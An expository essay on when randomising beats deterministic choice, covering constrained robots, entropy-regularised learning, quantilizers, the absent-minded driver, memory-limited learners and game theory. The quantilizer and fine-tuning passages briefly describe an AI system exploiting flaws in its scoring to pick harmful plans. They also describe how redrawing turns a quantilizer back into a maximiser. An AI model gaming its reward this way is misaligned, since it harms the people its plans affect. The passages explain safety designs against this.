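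Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, ask the same question about the risk measures that planners use. A planner may do strictly better by randomising under some common measures that penalise a plan for how far its results spread around their average. When the probabilities are known, the planner doesn't need to randomise if the measure is convex and anything in between the options can also be chosen. For example, an investor who can split money between two funds has no need to toss a coin between them. When the probabilities are unknown, for any ambiguity-averse measure that meets a mild continuity condition, Delage and colleagues can construct a problem in which randomising is strictly better.

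### Limits on average cost

A delivery robot can take a fast route, which is worth 10 and uses 4 units of battery, or a slow one, which is worth 6 and uses 1. It may use no more than 2 units per trip on average. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow one earns 6 and leaves half the allowance unused. If the robot takes the fast route with probability x, it uses 1 + 3x units on average, so x can be as high as 1/3. At x = 1/3, it earns an average of 7.33 per trip.

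The robot's objective is still linear in probabilities. Mixing helps because the battery limit prevents the robot from taking the better route every time. If the robot instead had no limit but lost 4/3 of a unit of utility for each unit of battery it used, both routes would be worth 4.67 and every mixing probability would be equally good. The limit determines which probability is best, because only a probability of 1/3 uses up the battery allowance exactly.

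Engineers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. With finitely many states and actions and a single limit, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most one state, and each further limit adds at most one more random choice.

Randomising is often just a convenience here, since a robot that can count could take the fast route on every third trip and get the same result. A limit on the average also allows individual trips to exceed it. The robot uses 4 units on a third of its trips, which is harmless if the limit is there to save electricity. If the limit were on radiation doses, a safe average could still include doses that harm a patient. A designer who needs the limit to hold every time has to apply it to each trip, and the robot then has no reason to mix routes.

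### Entropy bonuses and the softmax rule

Zollman imagines a traveller who simply enjoys not knowing which trip they will take. Engineers build something similar into machines by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The usual measure is entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 for a deterministic policy and ln 2, or 0.69, for a fair coin. The agent maximises

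J(π) = Σ π(a) U(a) + T · H(π),

where T, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus.

To find the best policy, let Z = Σ exp(U(a)/T) and define π*(a) = exp(U(a)/T)/Z. Then U(a) = T ln π*(a) + T ln Z, and putting this into J gives

J(π) = T ln Z − T Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so π* is the unique best policy. Under π*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(utility/temperature). This is the softmax rule, which also turns a language model's scores into probabilities.

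With two actions worth 1 and 0, it gives:

| Temperature | Probability of the better action | Average utility | Value including the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.063 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 1.948 |

Always taking the better action is worth 1 at every temperature, and mixing is worth more, so the agent strictly prefers to mix even though this lowers its average utility. It never stops mixing entirely. Even if one action is worse than the other by ten times the temperature, the agent takes it about once in 22,000 choices. A robot that makes ten choices a second would take the worse action roughly every 37 minutes.

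Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning applies the bonus at every step. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes a smoother function,

V(s) = T ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. The agent then chooses by softmax over Q. The bonus keeps the agent exploring and, as Belomestny and colleagues noted, makes the optimisation smoother. Engineers often switch off the random draws once training is over, which suggests that they wanted the randomness for the training and not for the task.

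A more general version penalises the agent for leaving a default policy δ. It replaces the bonus with −T times the divergence of π from δ, and the same derivation gives

π*(a) ∝ δ(a) · exp(U(a)/T).

A common way to fine-tune language models uses this objective. The default is the model before fine-tuning, the actions are whole answers, and the utility is a score from a second model trained on people's judgements. If the default gives a good answer 10 per cent of the time, and good answers score 1 and bad ones 0, the ideal fine-tuned model gives a good answer 45 per cent of the time with T = 0.5 and almost always with T = 0.1. The penalty keeps the text fluent and makes it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the scoring. It does not reward randomness as such, and if the default always gave the same answer, the fine-tuned model would too.

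Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) considers whether such a penalty could measure a real cost. One argument is that the cost must be proportional to the divergence if it satisfies a few axioms, such as that narrowing down a choice in two stages costs the same as doing it all at once. Another, from physics, is that confining a gas particle to half of its box takes a minimum amount of work, and picking one of two equally likely actions reduces uncertainty by as much as confining the particle does. Brains and computers use far more energy than this minimum, so the claim that their costs are proportional to it is a hypothesis.

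If the hypothesis is right, an agent that follows the softmax rule acts randomly because it starts out undecided and stops deliberating when more precision isn't worth the effort, not because it uses randomness for anything. Icard connects this to a habit called probability matching. When one lever pays out 70 per cent of the time and another pays out the other 30 per cent, people often pull them in those proportions. They win 58 per cent of the time, but could win 70 per cent by always pulling the first.

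### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser. It uses a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the plans human engineers would come up with. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability under D, and picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to D.

Suppose D covers 10,000 equally likely plans, one of which would be a disaster that the utility function doesn't capture. An engineer picks that plan one time in 10,000. A maximiser picks it every time if it scores highest, which may well happen if the disaster comes from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random among the 100 highest-scoring plans, so its chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100.

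The general bound follows in two lines. The quantilizer's probability for a plan, Q(a), is D(a)/q if the plan is in the top fraction and 0 if it is not, apart from a plan on the boundary, which gets something in between. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution, and the designer does not need to know what the cost is.

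Randomising limits the worst-case expected cost when the designer knows only that the engineers' plans have an average cost of at most C. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the plan whose probability the machine has raised most, and the machine's expected cost is C times the factor of that increase. Always picking the same plan raises that plan's probability by a factor of 10,000. To keep the factor to at most 1/q, the machine must spread its choices. The quantilizer is the best policy under this cap because it gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the cap allows. Like the bettor at the urn, it hedges against what it doesn't know, in this case which plans are dangerous. A pseudorandom draw would work just as well, provided that the seed is unrelated to which plans are dangerous.

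The strength of the guarantee depends on how good the trusted distribution is, and it weakens quickly if the machine quantilizes one step at a time. With q = 0.01, the factor of 100 per step could compound to as much as 100¹⁰ over ten steps. A designer would do better to apply the method once, to whole plans.

### Wanting to flip again

Suppose the urn bettor's coin lands heads, so they have to bet on red. Before the toss they were sure of an expected utility of 0.5, and now they are sure of only 0.3. Like Zollman's traveller, they would now want to toss again, and would rather not have seen the result. But another toss would put them back in the same position, so they might go on tossing for ever. The traveller is even worse off after rolling a six, which leaves them with a trip that guarantees 0.30 when they could have booked one that guarantees 0.74.

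Zollman considers this the central difficulty for any theory on which mixing is strictly better. It arises even when the reason for mixing is fairness. A parent who can attend only one of two children's events may toss a coin to give both an equal chance, but the child who loses can ask for another toss on the same grounds.

Redrawing is dangerous for a quantilizer. If it draws k plans and keeps the one that scores best, the bound on its expected cost rises from 1/q to k/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. If it keeps redrawing to find higher-scoring plans, it ends up as a maximiser.

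The simplest reply is that the agent can commit to the first draw. The traveller can ask a friend to roll the die and book the trip, and an engineer can write a program that carries out the first draw without reconsidering. Such commitment is easier for machines than for people. But although it prevents the agent from changing its mind, it doesn't show that changing its mind would be wrong.

A deeper reply is that an agent should judge whole policies, not the choices that remain after each event. Infra-Bayesian agents do this through their update rule. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent keeps the value its plan would have earned there and adds it to the value of what it does now. As Aryal and colleagues explain, this keeps the agent's later judgements in line with its original ones. After the bettor's coin lands heads, the tails half of the plan still contributes ½(1 −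 p), and the options compare as follows:

| After heads | Value | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red, as planned | ½p + ½(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| Toss again | ¼ + ½(1 − p) | 0.4 |
| Bet on black | ½(1 − p) + ½(1 − p) | 0.3 |

The bettor now has a reason to keep to the plan. The drawback is that a coin with no connection to the urn has changed how they rank red and black, and that they give weight to a bet they know they will not make. *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger, 2015) shows that drawbacks of this kind are hard to avoid. In the paper's framework, an agent whose later preferences always agree with its earlier plans is indifferent to tossing a coin before the uncertain event.

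Judging whole policies seems reasonable for a machine, because its designer has to choose its program before any coin is flipped. This does not show that the designer should care about the worst case.

### When people choose the coin

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times in a row, after telling them the questions would repeat. A large majority still changed some of their answers. Forgetting can hardly explain this, and people may have been deliberately spreading their choices across the options.

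*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) tested the urn argument. Participants could bet on white, which had a known 49 per cent chance of winning, or on green or yellow, whose proportions in a second urn were unknown. Some could also choose a coin bet, in which someone else would toss a coin and bet on green or yellow for them. The coin bet wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so it has better odds than white. Some participants first watched a video that explained this. Others watched a video with similar structure and wording that pointed out that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed.

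| Video shown | Chose white | Chose green or yellow | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| The coin always gives an even chance | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| The odds are unknown after the toss | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Both | 23% | 21% | 55% |

The groups had only 44 to 56 people each, but the jump from 26 to 67 per cent is too large to be due to chance. Many people seem to want the hedge once they understand it. However, 23 per cent still chose white after both videos, which neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion can explain. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, model people who avoid tossing a coin beforehand because it gives them more uncertain events to think about and, in their view, doesn't protect them.

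Other participants had no coin bet and had to imagine a toss and follow it themselves. After both videos, 58 per cent of them chose white, compared with 23 per cent of those who could have the toss carried out for them. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35 per cent of people cannot make a random choice and hold themselves to it, and so would value a device that randomises for them.

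## Randomising when memory is limited

The agents in the last section had reason to randomise because of what they valued. An agent with ordinary values can also have reason to randomise if it cannot carry out every deterministic plan, most commonly because its memory is limited. Icard argues that lack of time and lack of memory are the only good reasons to randomise, so long as the state of the world does not depend on how the agent chooses.

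An agent that has to act now should take the best option it has found so far, even if that option involves tossing a coin. Icard calls this reason for randomising banal but unassailable. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to work out a clever plan, but knows that a coin toss gives an even chance of shooting away from the goalkeeper's dive. The argument has a gap, because if the footballer has even a rough probability for each dive, one side must be at least as good as the toss, which is worth only the average of the two sides. The toss is strictly better only for someone who has no such probability and wants a guaranteed even chance.

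Lack of memory is a stronger reason, because it applies even to an agent with exact probabilities, ordinary utilities and unlimited time to plan.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next to get home. Getting home is worth 4. Taking the first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, and missing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other.

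The plan "pass the first exit and take the second" would be worth 4, but a driver who cannot tell the exits apart cannot follow it. That leaves just two deterministic policies: always exit, worth 0, and always continue, worth 1. A coin toss before setting out would choose between these two and would never get the driver home. But suppose the driver makes a new draw at each exit and continues with probability q. The expected utility is

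V(q) = 4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²,

which is highest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Over nine typical trips, the possibilities compare as follows:

| How the driver chooses | Dangerous area | Home | Motel | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| One draw before leaving, "always continue" with probability 2/3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.67 |
| New draw at each exit, continue with probability 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
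| With a working memory | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

On two trips in nine, the random draws result in the plan that the driver could not follow on purpose. Zollman calls this a victory for randomisation but not really for mixing, because the driver reaches an outcome that neither deterministic policy can produce.

### Second thoughts at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein also raised a puzzle about whether the driver would keep to this plan once on the road. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 and comes to an exit. Over nine trips, the driver reaches the first exit nine times and the second six times on average, so the chance that the driver is at the second exit is 6/15, or 2/5.

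Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that the driver is now deciding only what to do at this exit, and should assume that they follow the plan at the other one. Exiting is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the second exit gives the driver 1. Continuing from the first takes them to the second, where following the plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Under any other plan the driver would prefer to deviate, for example by exiting if the plan was always to continue, or by continuing if it was always to exit.

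The figure of 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 the driver expected on leaving, but the driver's prospects have not improved. The 8/5 is an average over decisions, so it counts trips that go past the first exit twice, once for each decision.

The driver might object that they are the same person at both exits and will reason in the same way at each, so any change of mind will apply to both. If they keep the 3/5 chance of being at the first exit and let x be the new probability of continuing, the expected utility is

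3/5 × (4x − 3x²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3x).

This is highest at x = 1/3, where it is 9/5, so the driver would want to switch. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 on every trip would average only V(1/3) = 1, the same as always continuing. The mistake is to change the plan at both exits but still use the old plan's probability of being at the first exit. For a driver who continues with probability 1/3, that probability is 3/4, not 3/5. Correcting it and revising the plan repeatedly leads to x = 4/9, which averages 1.19, still less than the original plan. Because this way of reasoning predictably leaves the driver worse off, the puzzle is evidence against the reasoning rather than the original plan.

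Zollman describes a professor who should turn after the second of two identical barns but can't tell which barn they are at. Turning after the first gives 0, turning after the second gives 3, and never turning gives 1. The best plan is to turn with probability 1/4 at each barn, which is worth 9/8 on average. At a barn, the professor calculates a 3/7 chance that it is the second, so turning for certain is worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7. Zollman says that this is better than keeping to the plan. But if the professor follows the plan at the other barn, driving on at this one is worth 4/7 × 3/2 + 3/7 × 1, which is also 9/7, so they gain nothing by departing from the plan here. If they turned at every barn, they would always turn after the first and get 0.

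Unlike the urn bettor in the last section, who wanted to toss again after seeing the result, the driver does not want to draw again, because both results of the draw are equally good at either exit.

### Where Kuhn's theorem fails

By Kuhn's theorem, an agent with perfect recall can get the same results by randomising once before play as by randomising afresh at each decision. This equivalence can fail without perfect recall, as it does in the absent-minded driver problem. Icard generalises the argument to any machine with a fixed number of memory states.

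1. If the agent picks one deterministic machine of that size at random before it starts, it cannot beat the best of them.
2. A machine that makes new draws as it goes can act differently each time it meets the same situation. Its behaviour is equivalent to a random choice among a much larger set of deterministic machines, and many of these need more memory than the agent has.
3. The randomising machine can therefore be worth more than every deterministic machine of the same size.

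The theorem about mixtures still holds, but here the best plan in the mixture is one that the agent cannot carry out.

Kuhn's theorem can fail in the other direction too. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the second fork having forgotten which way it turned at the first. If an engineer tosses a coin in the depot and loads either an "always left" or an "always right" program, the robot turns the same way at both forks, because the program in effect stores the result of the toss. A robot that tosses a coin at each fork cannot match this, since two fair tosses agree only half the time. Zhu and Lin prove a similar result for strategies that depend only on the last few steps of a game. A random choice among such strategies, made at the start, may have no equivalent that randomises during play with the same limited memory.

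A short memory does not always give an agent a reason to randomise. Zhu and Lin consider an agent that can see the present state of the game and whose opponents respond only to that state and the last K steps. The agent then has a deterministic best reply that also looks back only K steps, because nothing earlier affects what its opponents will do. However, if an opponent has picked one of several such strategies at random, the whole history may be relevant, since every past move is a clue to which one it picked. The driver, unlike Zhu and Lin's agent, has forgotten something relevant to the present state and cannot see it from the road.

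### A learner with two memory states

Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover showed in the early 1970s that chance also helps a learner that must draw conclusions from more data than it can store. In Icard's example, someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins, and a machine must guess which. Coin 1 lands heads 99 per cent of the time and coin 2 lands heads 90 per cent, and the two are equally likely to be in use. The machine has only two memory states, "my guess is 1" and "my guess is 2", so it cannot count.

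A natural deterministic rule is to start with guess 1 and change to guess 2 at the first tails. This works well for a while, but coin 1 also lands tails eventually, and then the machine can never change back. Another deterministic rule is to guess 1 after heads and 2 after tails. Its accuracy doesn't fall over time, but it is only 54.5 per cent, and no deterministic machine with two states does better in the long run.

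The best randomised machine also changes to guess 2 at any tails. After each heads, however, it goes back to guess 1 with a small probability ε. If coin 1 is in use, the machine leaves guess 1 with probability 0.01 per toss and returns with probability 0.99ε, so in the long run it is right for a share

0.99ε / (0.99ε + 0.01)

of the time. If coin 2 is in use, the share is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9ε).

Raising ε improves the first figure and worsens the second. Their average is highest at ε ≈ 0.034, where they are equal at about 0.77.

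| Tosses seen | Change for good at the first tails | Guess from the latest toss | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 54.5% | 77% |
| 200 | 57% | 54.5% | 77% |
| 500 | 50% | 54.5% | 77% |

Occasionally returning to guess 1 lets the machine recover from a misleading tails. If coin 2 is in use, the return is a mistake, but another tails soon corrects it. Icard reports that randomising helps in the same way with other finite numbers of states and hypotheses.

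### Acting without a memory

Icard also returns to the driver at the stop sign, who now faces 35 signs in a row. Each sign has a one in ten chance of being watched by an officer, and a ticket still costs 20. Each stop wears out the brakes more than the one before, so K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip any three signs, which costs 27.1 on average. A driver who cannot remember their earlier stops cannot follow this plan. Always stopping costs 28.1, and always skipping costs about 70 on average. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs 27.4 on average, so randomising achieves about 70 per cent of the improvement that memory would bring. If the signs looked different from one another, the driver would not need to randomise, because they could decide in advance which three to skip, such as three next to petrol stations.

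Machines often have to act using sensors that cannot distinguish one place from another. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start one step to the left or one step to the right of its charger, and the two places look the same to it. If it moves the wrong way, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Reaching the charger on the first move is worth 1, and each extra move multiplies this value by 0.9.

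| Policy | Chance of ever reaching the charger | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always move right | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| One toss at the start, then always the same way | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| New toss before every move | 1 | 0.91 |
| Move right, then left if that failed | 1 | 0.95 |

Engineers call such a task a partially observable Markov decision process, and a policy that looks only at the latest observation is memoryless. In 1994 Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed that the best stochastic memoryless policy can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. For example, if each bump carries a penalty of one unit, the total penalty keeps growing for a robot stuck against the wall, while a robot that tosses a coin before each move hits the wall only once on average. Chance does not fully make up for memory, since a robot that can remember whether it has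 just hit the wall does better still without randomising.

Identical copies of a program can face the same difficulty if they cannot communicate. If two copies succeed only by printing different digits, any deterministic program fails, because both copies print the same one. If each copy chooses between two digits by tossing a coin, they succeed half the time. For a similar reason, computers searching together for a secret key without a central server can each pick regions of the search space at random. They duplicate some work, but they don't need a record of which computer has searched which region.

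Animals also seem to turn to randomness when a pattern becomes too long to remember. Icard describes experiments, published by Armando Machado in 1993, in which pigeons pecked a left or a right key and earned more food the more evenly they covered all sequences of a given length. The pigeons learned the best pattern for length one, which is alternation, and for length two, which is left, left, right, right. For length three, the shortest perfect pattern has eight steps. No pigeon found it, but nearly all of them ended up pecking in sequences statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. Poor memory may not be the whole explanation, since the eight-step pattern is also hard to discover.

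### More thought or more memory

Jaynes thought more thinking could always replace randomness and get better results from the same data. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Worse Than Random* (2008). In *Seq Rerun Worse Than Random*, the LessWrong user MinibearRex passes on a summary of it: if adding randomness improves a system, the system must have been doing worse than random, and anyone who can see this should be able to design a better system without randomness. Yudkowsky writes in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that when he sees a reported gain from noise, he looks for the place where the non-random version is being stupid.

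One of Yudkowsky's examples is a combination lock. A program that keeps trying 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, and guessing at random is much better. If the lock has four digits, random guessing takes 10,000 tries on average. Going through the combinations in order takes about 5,000, so the non-random method is better, as Yudkowsky says. But searching in order requires a record of the last combination tried, while random guessing doesn't. Alan Turing described the same trade-off in 1950, noting that someone searching through numbers at random need not keep track of those already tried but may try the same one twice. A person opening a real lock can read the last combination off the dials, so they can search in order without remembering it.

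The two-state learner is a harder case for Jaynes and Yudkowsky. It does badly without randomising, and the deterministic machines that do better need more memory. One of them guesses coin 2 if any of the last ten tosses was tails and coin 1 otherwise. It is right 78 per cent of the time, but it needs eleven memory states instead of two because it has to count the heads since the last tails, up to ten. A machine that could count all the tails in 100 tosses would be right about 99 per cent of the time. However much thought goes into the design, no deterministic machine with two states is right more than 54.5 per cent of the time in the long run. Jaynes's claim therefore fails for an agent that can't keep all its data, though it is plausible for one that does.

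Eleven states need only four bits of memory, so an engineer with this exact problem would just add the memory. A pseudorandom generator also has to store its place in its own sequence, so a two-state learner that relies on one has more than two states in total. Randomising therefore saves memory overall only if the randomness comes from a physical source or the program already has a generator for other purposes.

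Some memory-saving uses of chance are not counterexamples to Jaynes. Icard imagines a restaurant owner who wants to count the different people who came in over a year but cannot store a list of them. A good method uses a hash function, which here turns each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for that customer. The owner stores only the smallest number so far, which repeat visits do not change. With n different customers, the smallest number averages 1/(n + 1), so a value of 0.002 suggests about 500 customers. A single estimate is rough, but the owner can improve it by using several hash functions.

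Icard notes that no deterministic method with so little memory comes close for every possible sequence of customers, and treats this as another behaviour that no mixture of small deterministic machines can produce. But the method is such a mixture. Its only random choice is the owner's pick of a function at the start, and each function, once built into a machine, gives a deterministic method that needs no more memory. Each of these methods fails on some sequences, and picking at random protects the owner against an unlucky sequence. An owner who had probabilities for the sequences could pick the best function without randomising. The owner therefore randomises to get a worst-case guarantee, as the urn bettor did.

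### What complexity theory says about chance

Computer scientists ask a version of Jaynes's question when they ask whether the classes P and BPP are the same. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. BPP is the class that a program can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins and give a wrong answer, say, 1 per cent of the time. The exact error rate hardly matters, since running the program several times and taking the majority answer reduces it. Every problem in P is also in BPP. Researchers once hoped to find problems in BPP but not in P, which would have shown that coin tosses make some problems feasible. Most now believe that the two classes are the same, but nobody has proved it.

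The corresponding question about memory is whether L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the same class with coin tosses and a small chance of error allowed. As Hoza explains in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, the equation means that a program that always halts can do without its coin tosses if it is given at most a constant factor more memory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that L = BPL. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes this as one of the great conjectures of its kind short of P = BPP, and adds that its truth was never in serious doubt. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, calls the result a full derandomisation of randomised log space.

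The theorem is about a different kind of machine, so it does not refute the argument from limited memory. A program in L can reread its input any number of times. With a written list of 100,000 visits, the restaurant owner could count the different customers exactly by checking whether each name appears earlier in the list. The owner would need to store only two positions in the list and a running total, about 51 binary digits in all, though the count may take billions of comparisons. An owner who sees customers only as they arrive at the door cannot go back and check. Hellman and Cover's learner likewise sees each toss only once.

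The memory of a program in L also grows with its input. For an input of a million digits, the logarithm is about 20, and 20 binary digits are enough to count the tails in a million tosses. The learner has one binary digit of memory however many tosses it sees. Even a constant factor would change its problem, since doubling its memory would give it four states instead of two. The theorem applies even less to the absent-minded driver, who needs to act differently in two places that look the same, rather than answer a yes-or-no question about an input.

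Icard wrote in 2019 that most researchers expected P = BPP and also doubted that randomness would help in the memory version of the question. He therefore based his argument on machines with a fixed amount of memory, and the new proof does not affect that argument.

### When forgetting itself is random

Forgetting can also make an agent's choices random even if the agent doesn't intend to randomise. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2025), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, model someone who has many past experiences but recalls only a few at a time. After t experiences, each comes to mind with probability k/t, independently of the others, so the person recalls k of them on average. They then form beliefs as if these were their only experiences, and take the action that looks best. With k = 3 and a long history, the person recalls nothing in about one case in twenty and relies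 on their initial beliefs.

Such a person's choices keep varying even as they gain experience, because the number of memories they use stays about the same. Someone deciding whether to go to the gym, for example, may think of two good visits one week and three bad ones the next. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the frequencies of a person's actions settle down, those frequencies produce a mix of memories that leads the person to keep acting with the same frequencies. In a broad class of choices between two actions, the person takes the better one more often than the worse one. As k grows, their behaviour approaches that of someone with a perfect memory.

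The absent-minded driver uses chance to make up for a poor memory, whereas the gym-goer's memory is poor partly because chance affects which visits come to mind. The gym-goer's policy is deterministic, with one action for each set of beliefs. An observer who knew the policy, the gym-goer's original beliefs and which visits had come to mind could predict the choice with certainty, but one who knew only the full record of visits could at best give the probability of each choice.

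## Mixed strategies against an opponent

The absent-minded driver and the two-state learner had no opponent, but people who recommend choosing at random usually have in mind an opponent who gains by guessing the agent's choice. Being predictable is a disadvantage against such an opponent. The two basic theorems of game theory both rely on mixed strategies, but neither alone gives an expected-utility maximiser a reason to toss a coin.

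### Matching pennies and two theorems

Ann and Bob each place a coin heads or tails up, and then show each other. If the coins match, Bob pays Ann 1 unit, and if they differ, Ann pays Bob 1 unit. In every outcome, one player would have done better by turning their coin over, so no pair of deterministic strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose instead that Ann plays heads with probability p. Her expected payoff is 2p − 1 if Bob plays heads and 1 − 2p if he plays tails. The lower of these two numbers is highest at p = 1/2, where both are 0. Tossing a fair coin is therefore Ann's minimax strategy, the one with the highest worst-case expected payoff. Bob can hold her expected payoff to 0 by tossing a fair coin too. When both do so, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game.

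Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If A(i, j) is Ann's payoff when she takes action i and Bob takes action j, and x and y are their mixed strategies, then

max over x of min over y of Σ xᵢ yⱼ A(i, j) = min over y of max over x of Σ xᵢ yⱼ A(i, j).

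The left side is the most Ann can expect if Bob learns her probabilities before he chooses, and the right side is what she can expect if she learns his. With deterministic strategies, the two sides would be −1 and 1 in matching pennies, because whoever chooses second wins every time. With mixed strategies they are equal, and a player loses nothing by revealing their probabilities.

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, whether or not the game is zero-sum. One proof uses a rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities a little towards the actions that would do better than their present mix. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, no player has an action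 that does better than their present mix, so it is an equilibrium.

### Whose payoffs set the mix

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, uses a lopsided version of matching pennies that goes back to experiments by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
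| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Column expects 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. Row expects 1 + (k − 1)q from Top and 2 − q from Bottom. If either player strictly preferred one action, they would always take it. The other player would then have a single best reply, and the first would want to switch. In equilibrium both players must therefore be indifferent between their two actions. Column is indifferent when p = 1/2, and Row when q = 1/k.

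| k | Row plays Top | Column plays Left | Row's average prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.875 |

When Row's payoff from Top rises, Column plays Left less often, just enough that Top is no better for Row than Bottom. Row plays Top no more often than before, because each player's mix depends only on the opponent's payoffs.

Few people play this way. When k was 8, 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's participants in Row's position chose Top, and Foster finds that language models do much the same. A Column player who knew this would always play Right, and Row's average prize would fall to 1.04.

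The equilibrium mix is not always the safest one, either. When k is 2, the prizes always add up to 3, so the game is effectively zero-sum, and an even mix guarantees Row 1.5. When k is 8, an even mix still guarantees only 1.5, because Column may play Right. By playing Top one time in eight, Row could guarantee 1.875, which equals its average prize in equilibrium. A player who mixes for safety should therefore play the equilibrium mix in a zero-sum game, but not necessarily in other games.

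### Being out-thought

In equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes between are equally good for them. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann gets 0 on average from heads, from tails and from any mixture. She could toss a coin to keep Bob indifferent, but she has no interest in doing so for its own sake.

One reason for Ann to toss a coin is that Bob may be cleverer than she is. Icard describes a goalkeeper who expects the kicker to shoot right, as on the last three penalties, then realises that the kicker will expect this and shoot left, and then that the kicker may have foreseen that too. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, and the player who can follow it further wins. A fair coin removes that advantage, since Ann then loses half the rounds on average, however clever Bob is. If she instead plays heads with probability 0.75 and Bob works this out, he always plays tails and she loses three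 rounds in four.

This argument assumes that Bob's beliefs about Ann are accurate whichever strategy she adopts. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this assumption explicit. Ann then chooses as though Bob could see her probabilities, and the minimax strategy is best by definition. But Zollman asks why Ann should suppose that Bob would know if she changed her strategy.

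An opponent can come to know a player's strategy by learning it, which is a less mysterious explanation than mind-reading. Poker players meet the same opponents for years, so those opponents have time to work out a strategy that never changes. Zollman recounts that the professional Annie Duke played against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she could. She stopped trying to outguess him, chose a strategy that limited how much he could gain, and won.

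A minimax strategy limits a player's losses, but it can also win less than other strategies against an opponent who plays badly. Suppose Bob plays heads 60 per cent of the time. Ann would win an average of 0.2 units a round by always playing heads, but would win nothing on average by tossing a coin. A minimax strategy does better in poker, where weak players make moves that lose money against almost any strategy, but a player who studied the opponent could still win more.

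### The Bayesian objection

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should treat an opponent like any other source of uncertainty. If Ann is playing against Bob, she should use all her evidence about him to assign probabilities to his moves, and then maximise expected utility. According to a later account in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, no rule of rationality fixes those probabilities. Whether Bob is rational, and whether he thinks Ann is, are questions of fact. Two players can each meet every Bayesian standard without ending up in a Nash equilibrium.

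Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors thinks the opponent will play rock with probability 0.36 and paper and scissors with probability 0.32 each. Always playing paper then wins 0.04 units a round on average, while the equilibrium mix wins 0. Even a slight lean towards rock makes paper strictly better than any mixture.

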